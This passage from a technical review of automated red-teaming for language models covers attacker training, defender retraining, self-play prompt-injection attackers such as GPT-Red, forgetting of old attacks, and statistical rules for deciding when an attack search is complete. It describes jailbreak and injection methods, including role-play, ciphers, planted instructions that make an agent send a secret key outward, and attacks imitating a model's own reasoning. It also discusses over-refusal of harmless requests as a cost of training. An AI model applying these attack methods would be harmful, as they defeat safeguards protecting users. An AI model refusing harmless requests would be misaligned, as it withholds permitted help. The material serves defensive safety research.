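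Yun and colleagues compared this method with an ordinary GFlowNet that attacked a fixed target and received the same number of reward scores. They took 1,024 prompts from each finished attacker and trained a separate copy of the target to refuse each set. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, 31.28% of the new method's attacks succeeded against the copy trained on the ordinary GFlowNet's prompts, while only 0.07% of the ordinary GFlowNet's attacks succeeded against the copy trained on the new method's prompts. The 31.28% is an average of three runs that varied widely (standard deviation about 25 points), but three other target models gave similar results, with success rates of 24% to 31% for the new method and less than 1% for the ordinary GFlowNet.

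Part of this gap comes from the method's design. Its first 1,000 steps are an ordinary GFlowNet attack on the original model, so its training set should include much of what the ordinary attacker finds. Attackers whose prompts were used in neither training set provide a fairer test. Averaged over the four targets, a curiosity-driven attacker succeeded 16.4% of the time against models trained on the ordinary GFlowNet's prompts and 0.7% against those trained on the new method's. For REINFORCE, the figures were 6.6% and 0%.

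Yun and colleagues also used the prompts found against the 1.5-billion-parameter model to train nine other models, with up to 70 billion parameters. The trained models blocked between 97% and 99% of a pool of attacks from all the methods. Llama-3.3-70B blocked 99.3%, compared with 70.5% when trained on the ordinary GFlowNet's prompts. The pool included the new method's own attacks, which will have inflated its result.

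The variety of the attacks rose from round to round and levelled off after five rounds, with some categories of harm still missing. Against the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the attacks had by then covered six of the classifier's eleven categories. This was a large improvement on the earlier methods, which each converged on a single category.

As in the earlier GFlowNet experiments, the attacks were mostly plain requests, here at most 20 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). The experiment therefore shows that retraining broadens what an attacker asks for. It provides much less evidence about whether retraining makes an attacker switch methods, such as from role-play to ciphers, for a goal it has already achieved. The procedure also stored every success in each round, so its results aren't evidence for keeping only the first success.

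### More false successes in each round

As retraining makes real successes rarer, a judge's mistakes make up a larger share of the new training data. Suppose the earlier judge, which wrongly accepts 1% of failed attacks, is used in the three-family example. Failed attacks then make up 3% of the attacks it accepts in the first search, 16% after training blocks role-play attacks, and 50% after training blocks translation attacks too.

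Some of the prompts that the classifier in *Active Attacks* counted as attacks look harmless. One, which it filed under specialised advice, asked about the treatment of choice for tetanus patients. Training a model to refuse that question will make it less useful without making it safer. Yun and colleagues checked that the retrained model kept its scores on six general benchmarks, but these don't measure refusals of harmless requests.

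Programs that check for exact rules can also reward false successes. In one of OpenAI's training tasks for GPT-Red, the defending model was told not to use emojis or other special symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the program counted as a violation. Wallace and colleagues write that their attackers commonly exploit such ambiguities.

With each round, it becomes more important to have people review a sample and to include harmless requests. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) made over-refusal part of the search. Half of its starting requests were harmless, and getting the model to refuse one of those also counted as a successful attack. After training, the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the model answered stayed at 94.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and fell only from 90.8% to 89.4% for Llama 3.1 8B.

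### Twenty rounds with human writers

The clearest evidence that retraining itself improves the data comes from people rather than automated attackers. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, three groups of crowdworkers wrote statements about the same ten passages, for a model to judge whether each statement followed from its passage. One group worked without a model, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and the third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round on everything the group had written so far. Each group wrote 550 statements per round for 20 rounds, and other workers checked the labels.

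The researchers then trained a model on each group's data and tested it on nearly 1,000 statements, mostly written by experts who weren't trying to fool a model. Data from the group that faced the retrained model gave 84.4% accuracy, with 26% fewer errors than data from the group with no model. Data from the group that faced the fixed model fell in between. The fixed-model and retrained-model groups differed only in whether their model changed, so the gap between them is good evidence for retraining.

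In the first four rounds, however, the data written without a model gave the best results. The paper suggests that a model may struggle to learn from a small set of varied and difficult examples. This fits Hacohen and colleagues' finding that typical examples help most when few examples are labeled. A developer who stops after two or three rounds of attack and retraining may therefore conclude too soon that the procedure doesn't work.

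Retraining may have helped because it led workers to write more varied statements, whereas workers facing a fixed model could keep reusing a trick that had worked. The researchers measured how many word sequences each statement shared with its closest match in the same dataset. Overlap was lowest for statements aimed at the retrained model (39.5), compared with 41.2 for those written without a model and 41.9 for those aimed at the fixed model. Workers facing the retrained model also wrote more complex sentences as the rounds went on, and they fooled it less and less often.

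The improvement did not extend far beyond the ten passages. On two outside tests of the same task, models trained on the three kinds of data were about equally accurate, and none was clearly better than the original model. If refusal training behaves similarly, 20 rounds of attacks on one list of goals could make a model much safer on those goals but little safer on others.

The study also doesn't show that retraining can make up for stopping at the first success, because its workers each wrote ten statements per passage, and the training data included statements that had failed to fool the model. The approach that worked combined retraining with a longer search on each passage.

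### Training attacker and defender together

Self-play retrains the defender continuously by training it at the same time as the attacker. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) uses a single model in both roles. The model's attacks were 17.8% more diverse in meaning than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender.

OpenAI's GPT-Red is the largest published example. In each training episode, a program chooses a defending model and gives it a task, such as researching a question on the web. The program also gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the defender to send a secret key to an outside address. GPT-Red may change one thing the defender will read, for example a search result. It can test versions on the defender before it submits one. Both models' rewards depend on the submitted version, and the program discards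 the earlier ones.

This rule keeps only one attack per episode, but not necessarily the first that worked. In one published example, GPT-Red tested five versions of a prompt five times each. Four fooled the defender every time, and the fifth fooled it once. GPT-Red submitted one of the four. The other three never reached the training data, but they were small variations on the same trick, so little was lost.

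Most of the variety in the attacks has to come from many different episodes. The tasks include browsing, email, calendars, coding and reading screenshots, each with its own places to hide an instruction. That range could keep the attacks varied, much as choosing the method at random did in *TRIDENT*.

Wallace and colleagues found that the attack success rate fell each time the defender learned to resist the current strategy, then rose again when the attacker found another. Simple orders to override earlier instructions appeared early, while attacks that imitate the defender's own reasoning, so that it treats planted instructions as its own reasoning, appeared only later. We'd expect this order if training stops the easy kinds of attack first.

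But retraining the defender didn't always keep the attacker from repeating itself. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, self-play against a single defender often ended in mode collapse. Training against many defenders with different strengths worked better, because no single attack beat them all. In a test with nine defenders, attacks that had succeeded against one often failed against the others.

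MAGIC, an earlier method, also trains an attacker against a changing defender. Yu and colleagues report that after 150 training steps, its attacker succeeded 43.9% of the time on four models it had not trained against, but only 14.3% of the time after 300 steps. The untrained model it started from succeeded 33.5% of the time.

The paper's own method, DACE, adds a reward for attacks in neglected cells of a grid with 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles. Its attacker kept improving, from 63.5% at step 150 to 67.7% at step 300. Near the end of training, its attacks reached 106 of the 120 cells, while MAGIC's reached 55. However, most of DACE's attacks fell into a small part of the grid. Measured by Shannon entropy, which also reflects how evenly the attacks spread, DACE's variety was equivalent to using 32 cells equally, and MAGIC's to using 29. The rare cells may still matter for training, but the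 two attackers' usual output was about equally concentrated.

### How well GPT-5.6 resisted new attacks

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues measured how often each attack in a set succeeded over several trials, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back one dataset from each kind of task for testing, along with the whole domain of agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs programs. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks across these tests, and 89% in the best case.

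Training on the weaker half of the attacks gave substantial protection against the stronger half, which is encouraging for developers whose searches stop at weak attacks. OpenAI reports no model trained on the stronger half, so the result doesn't show that weak attacks are better training data. The two halves also came from the same attacker, so they probably share many strategies. Agentic coding is a better test of whether robustness generalises to new settings, although GPT-Red supplied attacks there too.

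Attacks written by people are a more independent check. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in a dataset from a public prompt-injection competition. One attack appeared to succeed, but that was a grading error.

These results mainly concern prompt injections, where the defender can often succeed by ignoring an instruction from an untrusted source. A jailbreak comes from the user, whose instructions the model normally follows, so the model has to judge whether the request itself is harmful. GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 shows that a developer can get strong results from one submitted attack per episode, given enough episodes and defenders. OpenAI didn't compare this procedure with one that kept the discarded attempts, so it's unclear whether keeping more of them would have improved the results.

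### When old attacks start working again

Closing an attack family helps only if the model keeps refusing those attacks after it is retrained. Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they train on something new, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Stopping at the first success could make this worse. In the three-family example, the second and third searches find no role-plays, so a model that trains only on the newest successes gets no further examples of refusing them.

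Yu and colleagues define forgetting by replaying old attacks. Let $H_{t_0}$ be the attacks that succeeded at time $t_0$, and let $\mathrm{ASR}_t(x)$ be the chance that attack x succeeds against the model at a later time t. Their measure is

$$F(t_0,t)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in H_{t_0}}\big[\mathrm{ASR}_t(x)-\mathrm{ASR}_{t_0}(x)\big]$$

A positive F means that the old attacks work better now than when the attacker found them. This measure of forgetting is too lenient for most purposes. Suppose an attack worked 90% of the time at first, 5% after the model trained on it, and 60% a few rounds later. The model has forgotten most of what it learned, but F is −30 percentage points, which counts as no forgetting. Comparing the current rate with the lowest rate since training would give a rise of 55 points.

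The simplest protection is to keep the old attacks and train on them again. Yun and colleagues pool the prompts from every round for the final training. Wang and colleagues go back to the original model each time and train it on the accumulated attacks, so that no round builds on a model that has already forgotten something. In their tests, the success rate of CodeAttack, which hides a request in a programming task, fell from 68.5% to 0% after the first retraining and stayed there after the second. They ran only two rounds, too few to show whether this would last over many rounds.

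DACE replays only the stored attacks that seem most dangerous. For each one, it records s successes and f failures and estimates the chance that the attack still works as

$$\hat p=\frac{1+s}{2+s+f}$$

The method multiplies both counts by 0.9 at the start of every round, so old evidence gradually loses weight. It then draws a random value for each attack from the plausible range given its counts, and replays the attacks with the highest values. An attack with few trials has a wide range, so it sometimes gets another test even if its estimate is low.

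The program deletes an attack when the estimate falls below 0.45 and the two counts add up to more than 2. A new attack starts with one success and an estimate of 0.67. If the model refuses it in each of the next two rounds, the estimate falls to 0.49 and then 0.38, and the program deletes it. This keeps the pool small, but it removes the attacks that the model has just learned to refuse, which are the ones it could later forget how to refuse. A developer worried about forgetting should keep copies outside the pool for testing.

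In Yu and colleagues' tests, new attacks from earlier versions of the attacker succeeded against later defenders at most 1.88% of the time. That run used the replay pool throughout, so the result doesn't show how much the defender would have forgotten without it. DACE also did better than MAGIC against attackers that neither had trained on. For example, PAIR's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B was 7.2% with DACE and 20.9% with MAGIC. DACE adds both a replay pool and a reward for covering the grid, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

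Forgetting may not be severe in every system. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains the defender on prompts from the newest version of the attacker. For the largest model, the attack success rate on the benchmark JailbreakBench still fell from 31.5% to 4.6% over ten rounds, though not steadily. The attacker earns less reward for prompts that resemble its earlier successes and has to beat several models, which may have kept its prompts varied enough to limit forgetting. However, a fixed benchmark can't show whether the specific attacks from earlier rounds had begun to work again.

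### What the extra rounds cost

Retraining a small model takes little time compared with training the attacker. In *Active Attacks*, it added 1 hour and 18 minutes, or about 6%, to a run of 22 and a half hours. Self-play on the largest models takes far more computing power. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with roughly as much as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent production model.

Searches take more queries as the model improves. In the three-family example, the third search takes 25 times as many as the first. Limiting the number of attempts shortens the search but also causes it to miss some of the remaining vulnerabilities. With PAIR's limit of 90, the third search would break only about 60 of the 100 goals, although all 100 are still vulnerable to ciphers.

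Human writers also need more time when the model is harder to fool. In the 20-round study, each statement written against a model cost about twice as much as one written without a model. According to the paper, this was still good value because adding ordinary statements no longer improved accuracy much.

A developer who can't afford to retrain a large model repeatedly could run the rounds on a small one, then train the large model once on all the attacks. Yun and colleagues' results with models of up to 70 billion parameters suggest that this can work for plain harmful requests. It is riskier for attacks tailored to one model's weaknesses, like those GPT-Red found in the test with nine defenders. Before training the large model, the developer should therefore test the attacks on it, then search it directly for weaknesses the small model didn't have.

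## Deciding when to stop by what is still being found

Retraining steers the attacker away from methods that have already worked. A red-teamer can get part of this effect without retraining by continuing to search on a goal after the first successful attack and stopping when new kinds of attack no longer turn up.

### Four other rules

All four rules below require the red-teamer to set a limit on attempts, and the first three also require knowing which attack family each success belongs to.

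1. **Stop after k families.** Continue until attacks from k different families have succeeded, and keep one from each.
2. **Switch after each success.** Try one family until it succeeds or uses up its share of the attempts, then move to the next. Stop when every family has had its turn.
3. **Stop after a quiet run.** Count the attempts since the last success from a new family, and stop when the count reaches m.
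4. **Spend the whole budget.** Make the same number of attempts on every goal and keep every success.

The first rule takes many more queries as k rises. On each attempt, the earlier attacker has a 20% chance of succeeding through role-play, 4% through translation and 1% through a cipher. It needs 4 attempts on average to succeed with one family, 21 with two and 105 with all three. For a list of 100 goals, setting k to 2 takes about 2,100 queries and yields successful cipher attacks on about 21 goals, compared with 400 queries and 4 goals when k is 1. The number of successful cipher attacks per query hardly changes, so for this attacker the rule is worth using only when the list of goals is fixed.

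The difficulty with stopping after a quiet run is choosing m, the number of attempts in a row without a new family. Once this attacker has found a role-play, each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a second family. The search will miss that second family 36% of the time if m is 20, and about 5% of the time if m is 60. In general, m attempts without a new family suggest that the chance of finding one is below about 3/m per attempt.

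### Switching families after a success

Switching helps most when the attacker always starts with its best method, like the one that makes up to five role-play attempts (20% each) and then up to five translations (4% each). Under this rule, a role-play success ends the role-plays but not the search. The expected number of queries per goal is

$$\frac{1-0.8^5}{0.2}+\frac{1-0.96^5}{0.04}=3.36+4.62=7.98$$

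Every goal now gets its translation attempts, so the search finds a working translation on 18.5% of goals, the same rate as a search that makes all ten attempts. It uses two fewer queries per goal because it doesn't repeat a family that has already worked.

| | Stop at first success | Switch after success | Make all ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries per goal | 4.9 | 8.0 | 10 |
| Goals with a working translation | 6.0% | 18.5% | 18.5% |
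| Goals with a translation, per query | 0.012 | 0.023 | 0.018 |
| From 1,000 queries: goals tried | 205 | 125 | 100 |
| Goals with a working role-play | 138 | 84 | 67 |
| Goals with a working translation | 12 | 23 | 18 |
| Goals with both | 0 | 16 | 12 |

(The figure of 0.020 given earlier for the full search counted every translation success, including second and third ones on the same goal.)

A red-teamer who already has plenty of role-plays should skip them altogether rather than just switch, which would raise the number of goals with a translation to 0.04 per query.

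Switching also limits the damage from a judge's mistake. If the judge wrongly counts a role-play attack as successful, the red-teamer loses the chance to find one that would have worked on that goal, but still tries the translation attacks.

### Estimating what the search has missed

None of these rules tells the red-teamer how many families remain. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, gets at this from the families that have turned up exactly once. If N is the number of successes and $f_1$ is the number of families with a single success, then

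$$P(\text{next success is from an unseen family})\approx\frac{f_1}{N}$$

With 60 successes and 12 families seen once, the estimate is 20%.

To see why it works, take one success out of the 60 and check whether its family appears among the other 59. For 12 of the successes it doesn't, so each of those would have counted as a new family if it had come last. More formally, if family f supplies a share $s_f$ of successes, the expected value of $f_1/N$ is

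$$\sum_f s_f(1-s_f)^{N-1}$$

This is exactly the chance that a success belongs to a family absent from the N − 1 before it.

The 20% is the chance that the next success, rather than the next attempt, belongs to a new family. If the 60 successes took 240 attempts, the chance that the next attempt finds a new family is 12/240, or 5%, so finding one takes about 20 attempts. The developer can then decide whether a new family is worth that many attempts.

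A related formula, Chao1, estimates the number of missing families as $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, where $f_2$ is the number of families seen twice. If six families in the example had two successes each, about 12 would remain unseen, and probably more, since the formula is designed as a lower bound. *Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors for C/C++ Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) treats a list of categories as complete only if the Good–Turing estimate is below 5% and the Chao1 estimate is below one missing category. The 60 attacks would fail both tests.

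Sixty successes are also too few for a precise estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews a mathematical guarantee for the estimate, with a margin of error that shrinks only with the square root of the number of successes. At 60 successes and 95% confidence, one part of that margin is 27 percentage points, which is more than the estimate itself. The guarantee covers the worst case, and the usual error is smaller, but a red-teamer should pool successes from many goals before relying on the estimate.

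### How the estimate works in software testing

Software testers also have to decide when to stop. A fuzzer looks for faults by running a program on huge numbers of machine-generated inputs, and it can run indefinitely. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each path an input can take through the program as a species, and uses ecologists' methods for estimating how many species a survey has missed. In the experiments, a fuzzer based on AFL, a widely used tool, was run ten times on each of six programs. For four of them, the table shows the average number of paths found and, in brackets, the share of all reachable paths this represents, as estimated with Chao1.

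| Program | After 6 hours | After 48 hours | After 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| json | 2,612 (98.7%) | 2,657 (99.9%) | 2,665 (99.9%) |
| ffmpeg | 2,420 (71.8%) | 2,554 (99.3%) | 2,568 (99.6%) |
| openssl | 1,041 (86.3%) | 1,356 (93.3%) | 1,444 (88.6%) |
| libxml2 | 5,071 (57.3%) | 6,672 (67.3%) | 7,656 (66.0%) |

The estimates gave a good indication of how much remained to be found. For json, the fuzzer was nearly finished after six hours. For libxml2, the estimate of 66.0% after 100 hours implied a total of about 11,600 paths, and the fuzzer found about 10,800 when Böhme let it run for 800 hours. The openssl estimate was too optimistic at 48 hours and fell as the fuzzer kept finding new paths.

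AFL has an optional quiet-run stopping rule, which ends the search when a full pass through its stored inputs finds no new path, once it has made at least 100 passes. This rule would have stopped the openssl run after about six hours, before it found 400 of the paths in the table. It would have kept the ffmpeg run going beyond 48 hours, although the next 52 hours produced only 14 more paths. A fixed m can therefore be too short for one target and too long for another, and the same is likely true of attack goals.

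Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, point out that the Good–Turing estimate is also biased when one input can reach many new pieces of code at once. In their illustration, the hundredth input reaches a long branch of the program and raises the number of pieces seen only once from 4 to 1,021. The estimate jumps to 10.21, which can't be a probability. They instead count the inputs that reach a piece seen only once, here 3 out of 100, rather than the pieces themselves. On eight real programs, this cut the median error to a fifth, and a tester using the older estimate would have wasted seven times as much time before stopping. Red-teamers who label attacks by technique need the same correction, because one attack may combine several techniques. An attack that introduces three new techniques should count once.

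### Checking the estimate again and again

A red-teamer who checks the estimate after every success and stops the first time it falls below 5% will often stop because of a chance dip. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound that remains valid however often the tester checks it.

In their method, the tester bets that the chance of a new kind of failure has fallen below some threshold u. The stake starts at 1, and each test multiplies it by

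$$1+\lambda(u-\text{new})$$

Here "new" is 1 if the test reveals a new kind of failure and 0 if it doesn't, and λ sets the size of the bet. With u at 5% and λ at 1, a test multiplies the stake by 0.05 if it reveals a new failure and by 1.05 if it doesn't. Once the stake reaches 20, the tester can be 95% confident that the chance of a new failure is below 5%. Starting from a stake of 1, this takes 62 tests in a row without a new failure. New failures are common early in testing and would reduce the stake to almost nothing, so the method averages over many bets that begin at different times, and it therefore needs somewhat more tests.

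Li and colleagues tried this on 4,961 recorded sessions of coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 categories. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. Few red-teamers could make that many attempts for every goal, so the method suits decisions about a whole collection of attacks better than decisions about a single goal.

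### What makes the estimates wrong

These methods assume that the chance of finding something new falls as the search goes on. Li and colleagues let the tester change the mix of tasks, but only if the tester knows the probability of choosing each one. An attacker that revises its prompts or learns from its failures changes the chances in unknown ways.

The chance of finding something new can rise during a search. Böhme's fuzzer stored inputs that reached new code and built later ones from them, so it improved as it ran. In one run on the image library libjpeg-turbo, the number of paths found seemed to have levelled off at about 2,000, then jumped to about 2,500 after some 65 hours. A jailbreak attacker that discovers how to write a working cipher could cause a similar jump.

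New attacks can also become rare because the attacker has narrowed its methods, even though the model has other weaknesses. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes three runs that each ended at round 12, when the attacks on each goal had lost a set amount of variety. By then, the spread of the prompts' embeddings had fallen by 37% to 39%, partly because the prompts' length had changed, while the attack success rate was still above its starting level. A red-teamer who sees this loss of variety should probably reset or replace the attacker before deciding that the search is complete.

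The way families are defined can change the estimate just as much. Kwon and colleagues applied two clustering rules to Jailbreak-R1's 79 successes. One produced 78 groups, 77 of them with a single member, so Good–Turing would put the chance that the next success falls in a new group at 97%. The other allowed no single-member groups and produced eight groups, so the estimate would be 0%. The red-teamer has to define the families before the search starts, and the definitions should be broad enough that a new family means a new weakness rather than a new plot.

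A published list of techniques makes the boundaries between attack families less arbitrary, though not exact. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) used a list of six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques to study prompt injections. A strong language model labelled each successful attack three times, in separate calls. The average overlap between two sets of labels was 96% for classes but only 84% for sub-techniques. Labelling mistakes matter more here than in most uses of such data, because putting one attack in the wrong family can create a family seen only once. Five such mistakes among 60 successes would raise the estimate by about eight percentage points.

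No estimate can count attack families that the attacker cannot produce. Damianakis and Psounis compared two search strategies on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter planted instructions while doing office tasks and banking. Each strategy had up to 529 attempts per scenario against the open model Qwen3.6-35B. One kept rewriting the benchmark's own attack, and the other tried every sub-technique on a list, then reworked the ones that failed.

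| | Rewriting one attack | Trying the whole list |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios broken | 67.0% | 42.9% |
| Techniques with a success by attempt 100 | 20 of 34 | 24 of 34 |
| Techniques with a success by attempt 529 | 20 of 34 | 31 of 34 |

The first strategy found nothing new in its last 429 attempts, so a quiet-run rule would have correctly ended it. But the model had more weaknesses than the 20 this strategy found, as at least 11 other techniques worked under the second strategy. A developer should therefore switch to a different attacker when a search stops turning up new weaknesses.

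Even 31 may be too low. AutoPI can keep going after a success, but Damianakis and Psounis stopped at the first one in each scenario to save queries. The list was in a fixed order with most ways of disguising text near the end, so AutoPI never tried them in scenarios where an earlier attack had succeeded.

### Dividing attempts among goals

Stopping rules also determine how a query budget is divided among goals. Suppose a red-teamer has made 40 attempts at each of three goals. The first goal has ten successes, all role-plays. The second has two successes, one role-play and one translation. The third has none.

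The Good–Turing estimate puts the chance that another attempt finds a new family at 0 for the first goal and 2/40, or 5%, for the second. The third goal has had no successes, but Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of success after n failures at 1/(n + 2), here 2.4%. The second goal should therefore come first, then the third, then the first, even though attacks on the first succeed most often. Estimates from two successes are very rough, and in practice the red-teamer would combine similar goals and still make a few attempts at each of the lower-ranked ones.

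Several red-teaming systems make such choices with a multi-armed bandit, a method for choosing repeatedly among options whose rewards are unknown. It balances using the option that has worked best so far against testing the others. *RedTWIZ* (2025) used bandits to choose attack strategies in a competition with limited queries, gathering information in a probing stage before the attacks counted. *Red-Bandit* (2025) chooses among attackers specialised in different styles, and it outperformed a competing method when the query budget allowed enough exploration.

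These systems are rewarded for successes, so they favour attacks that already work. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) shows how much a search can rely on one attack. It tested ways of ordering 30 known attacks on JailbreakBench's 100 goals, making up to five attempts per goal and stopping at the first success. The simplest method ranked the attacks by their past success rates and used the same order for every goal. Against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the first attack in that order broke 92% of the goals, and all five together broke 99%. Training data from this search would contain 92 examples of one attack and seven from the other four. Against GPT-5.2, which was harder to break, the first attack produced 36 of the 77 successes.

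Thompson sampling, one of the other methods, updates its estimates of the attacks' success rates as it runs. It ranks the attacks by random draws from their plausible success rates, much as DACE chooses which old attacks to replay. Each attack's range starts from its past record, which counts as much as five trials. An attack that used to work 80% of the time would need 17 failures in a row before its average estimate fell below that of an attack that used to work 10% of the time. Because the search ends at the first success, attacks lower in the order aren't tried on that goal, and their estimates don't change.

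When the aim is to collect training data, the bandit should be rewarded only for finding a combination of goal and family that the data lacks. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this with a system that attacks AI agents. One component looks for untested kinds of attack, and another builds on those that have shown promise. A vulnerability counts as unique if its consequence, method and place of attack form a new combination.

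| Component | Tests that succeeded | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Building on promising attacks only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Looking for untested kinds only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

A developer who chose between the first two by success rate would pick the one that found less than a third as many vulnerabilities. Using both did best, but each could propose up to eight tests per round, so together they may have had twice as many tests as either alone.

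Attempts also differ in how much computing they use. Damianakis and Psounis found that 529 attempts per scenario with their method took as much computing as 32 with PIMiner, an attacker that writes about ten thousand tokens per attempt. A budget in dollars or computing time is therefore fairer than one in attempts. When one attacker costs 10 to 100 times as much as another, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) suggests sampling a few hundred queries from each and forecasting which would find the most dangerous prompt with the rest of the budget.

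### What it costs to keep more

Every extra success needs checking. In the three-family example, 40 attempts at each of 100 goals produce 1,000 successes, which take a person 33 hours to check at two minutes each. Checking only one success for each combination of goal and family reduces this to about 214 successes and seven hours. The others can be held in reserve in case the first turns out not to be a real success.

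Some checks can be automatic. He et al. accept an attack only if fixed rules confirm that the harmful action took place, such as a call to the right tool with the right details. They report a total cost of at most $2 per vulnerability. This method works for agents whose actions leave a record, but not for judging whether a written answer is harmful.

Where only people can judge reliably, they can check a sample and use their labels to correct an automatic judge. Li and colleagues tested this kind of correction using a language model's labels as the ground truth. It cut the number of ground-truth labels needed from 3,045 to 896, but the search had to run for 8,943 sessions instead of 3,045. The search ran about 2.7 extra sessions for each label saved, which would be worthwhile if a human label costs more than running those sessions.

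The developer then has to keep the most common family from dominating training. The 1,000 successes consist of 800 role-plays, 160 translations and 40 ciphers. Weighting each attack by one over the size of its family would give the three families equal influence, but each cipher would then count 20 times as much as a role-play, and so would any harmless response that the judge had mistaken for a successful cipher attack. Weighting by one over the square root of the family's size is a compromise that gives role-plays 60% of the influence, translations 27% and ciphers 13%. A family may also need more than one example before a model can learn from it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing idea from cases never seen to cases with less than a chosen minimum of data.

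The number of harmless prompts has to grow with the number of attacks. At the two-to-one ratio used in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, 1,000 attacks need 2,000 harmless prompts. Some of these should use the same disguises as the attacks, or the model may learn to refuse every prompt written in cipher. Each new attack family that a longer search finds adds work, because someone has to write and check harmless requests in that form.

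### Which rule suits which conditions

The recommendations below are based on the calculations and the fuzzing results, because Damianakis and Psounis didn't train a defender on the attacks from their two strategies.

| Rule | Fixed or plentiful goals | Costly or cheap judging | One training round or many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first success | Plentiful, if the attacker varies its methods | Costly, if someone retests each success | Many, with old attacks kept for replay |
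| Stop after k families | Fixed | Costly, since there is one success per family to check | One |
| Switch after each success | Either, especially if the attacker has a favourite method | Either | One, or the first of many |
| Stop after a quiet run, or by Good–Turing | Fixed, with successes pooled across goals | Cheap, since every success also needs a family label | One, or many if the count restarts after each retraining |
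| Spend the whole budget | Fixed | Cheap, or costly if people check only a sample | One, since retraining would make many of the successes redundant |
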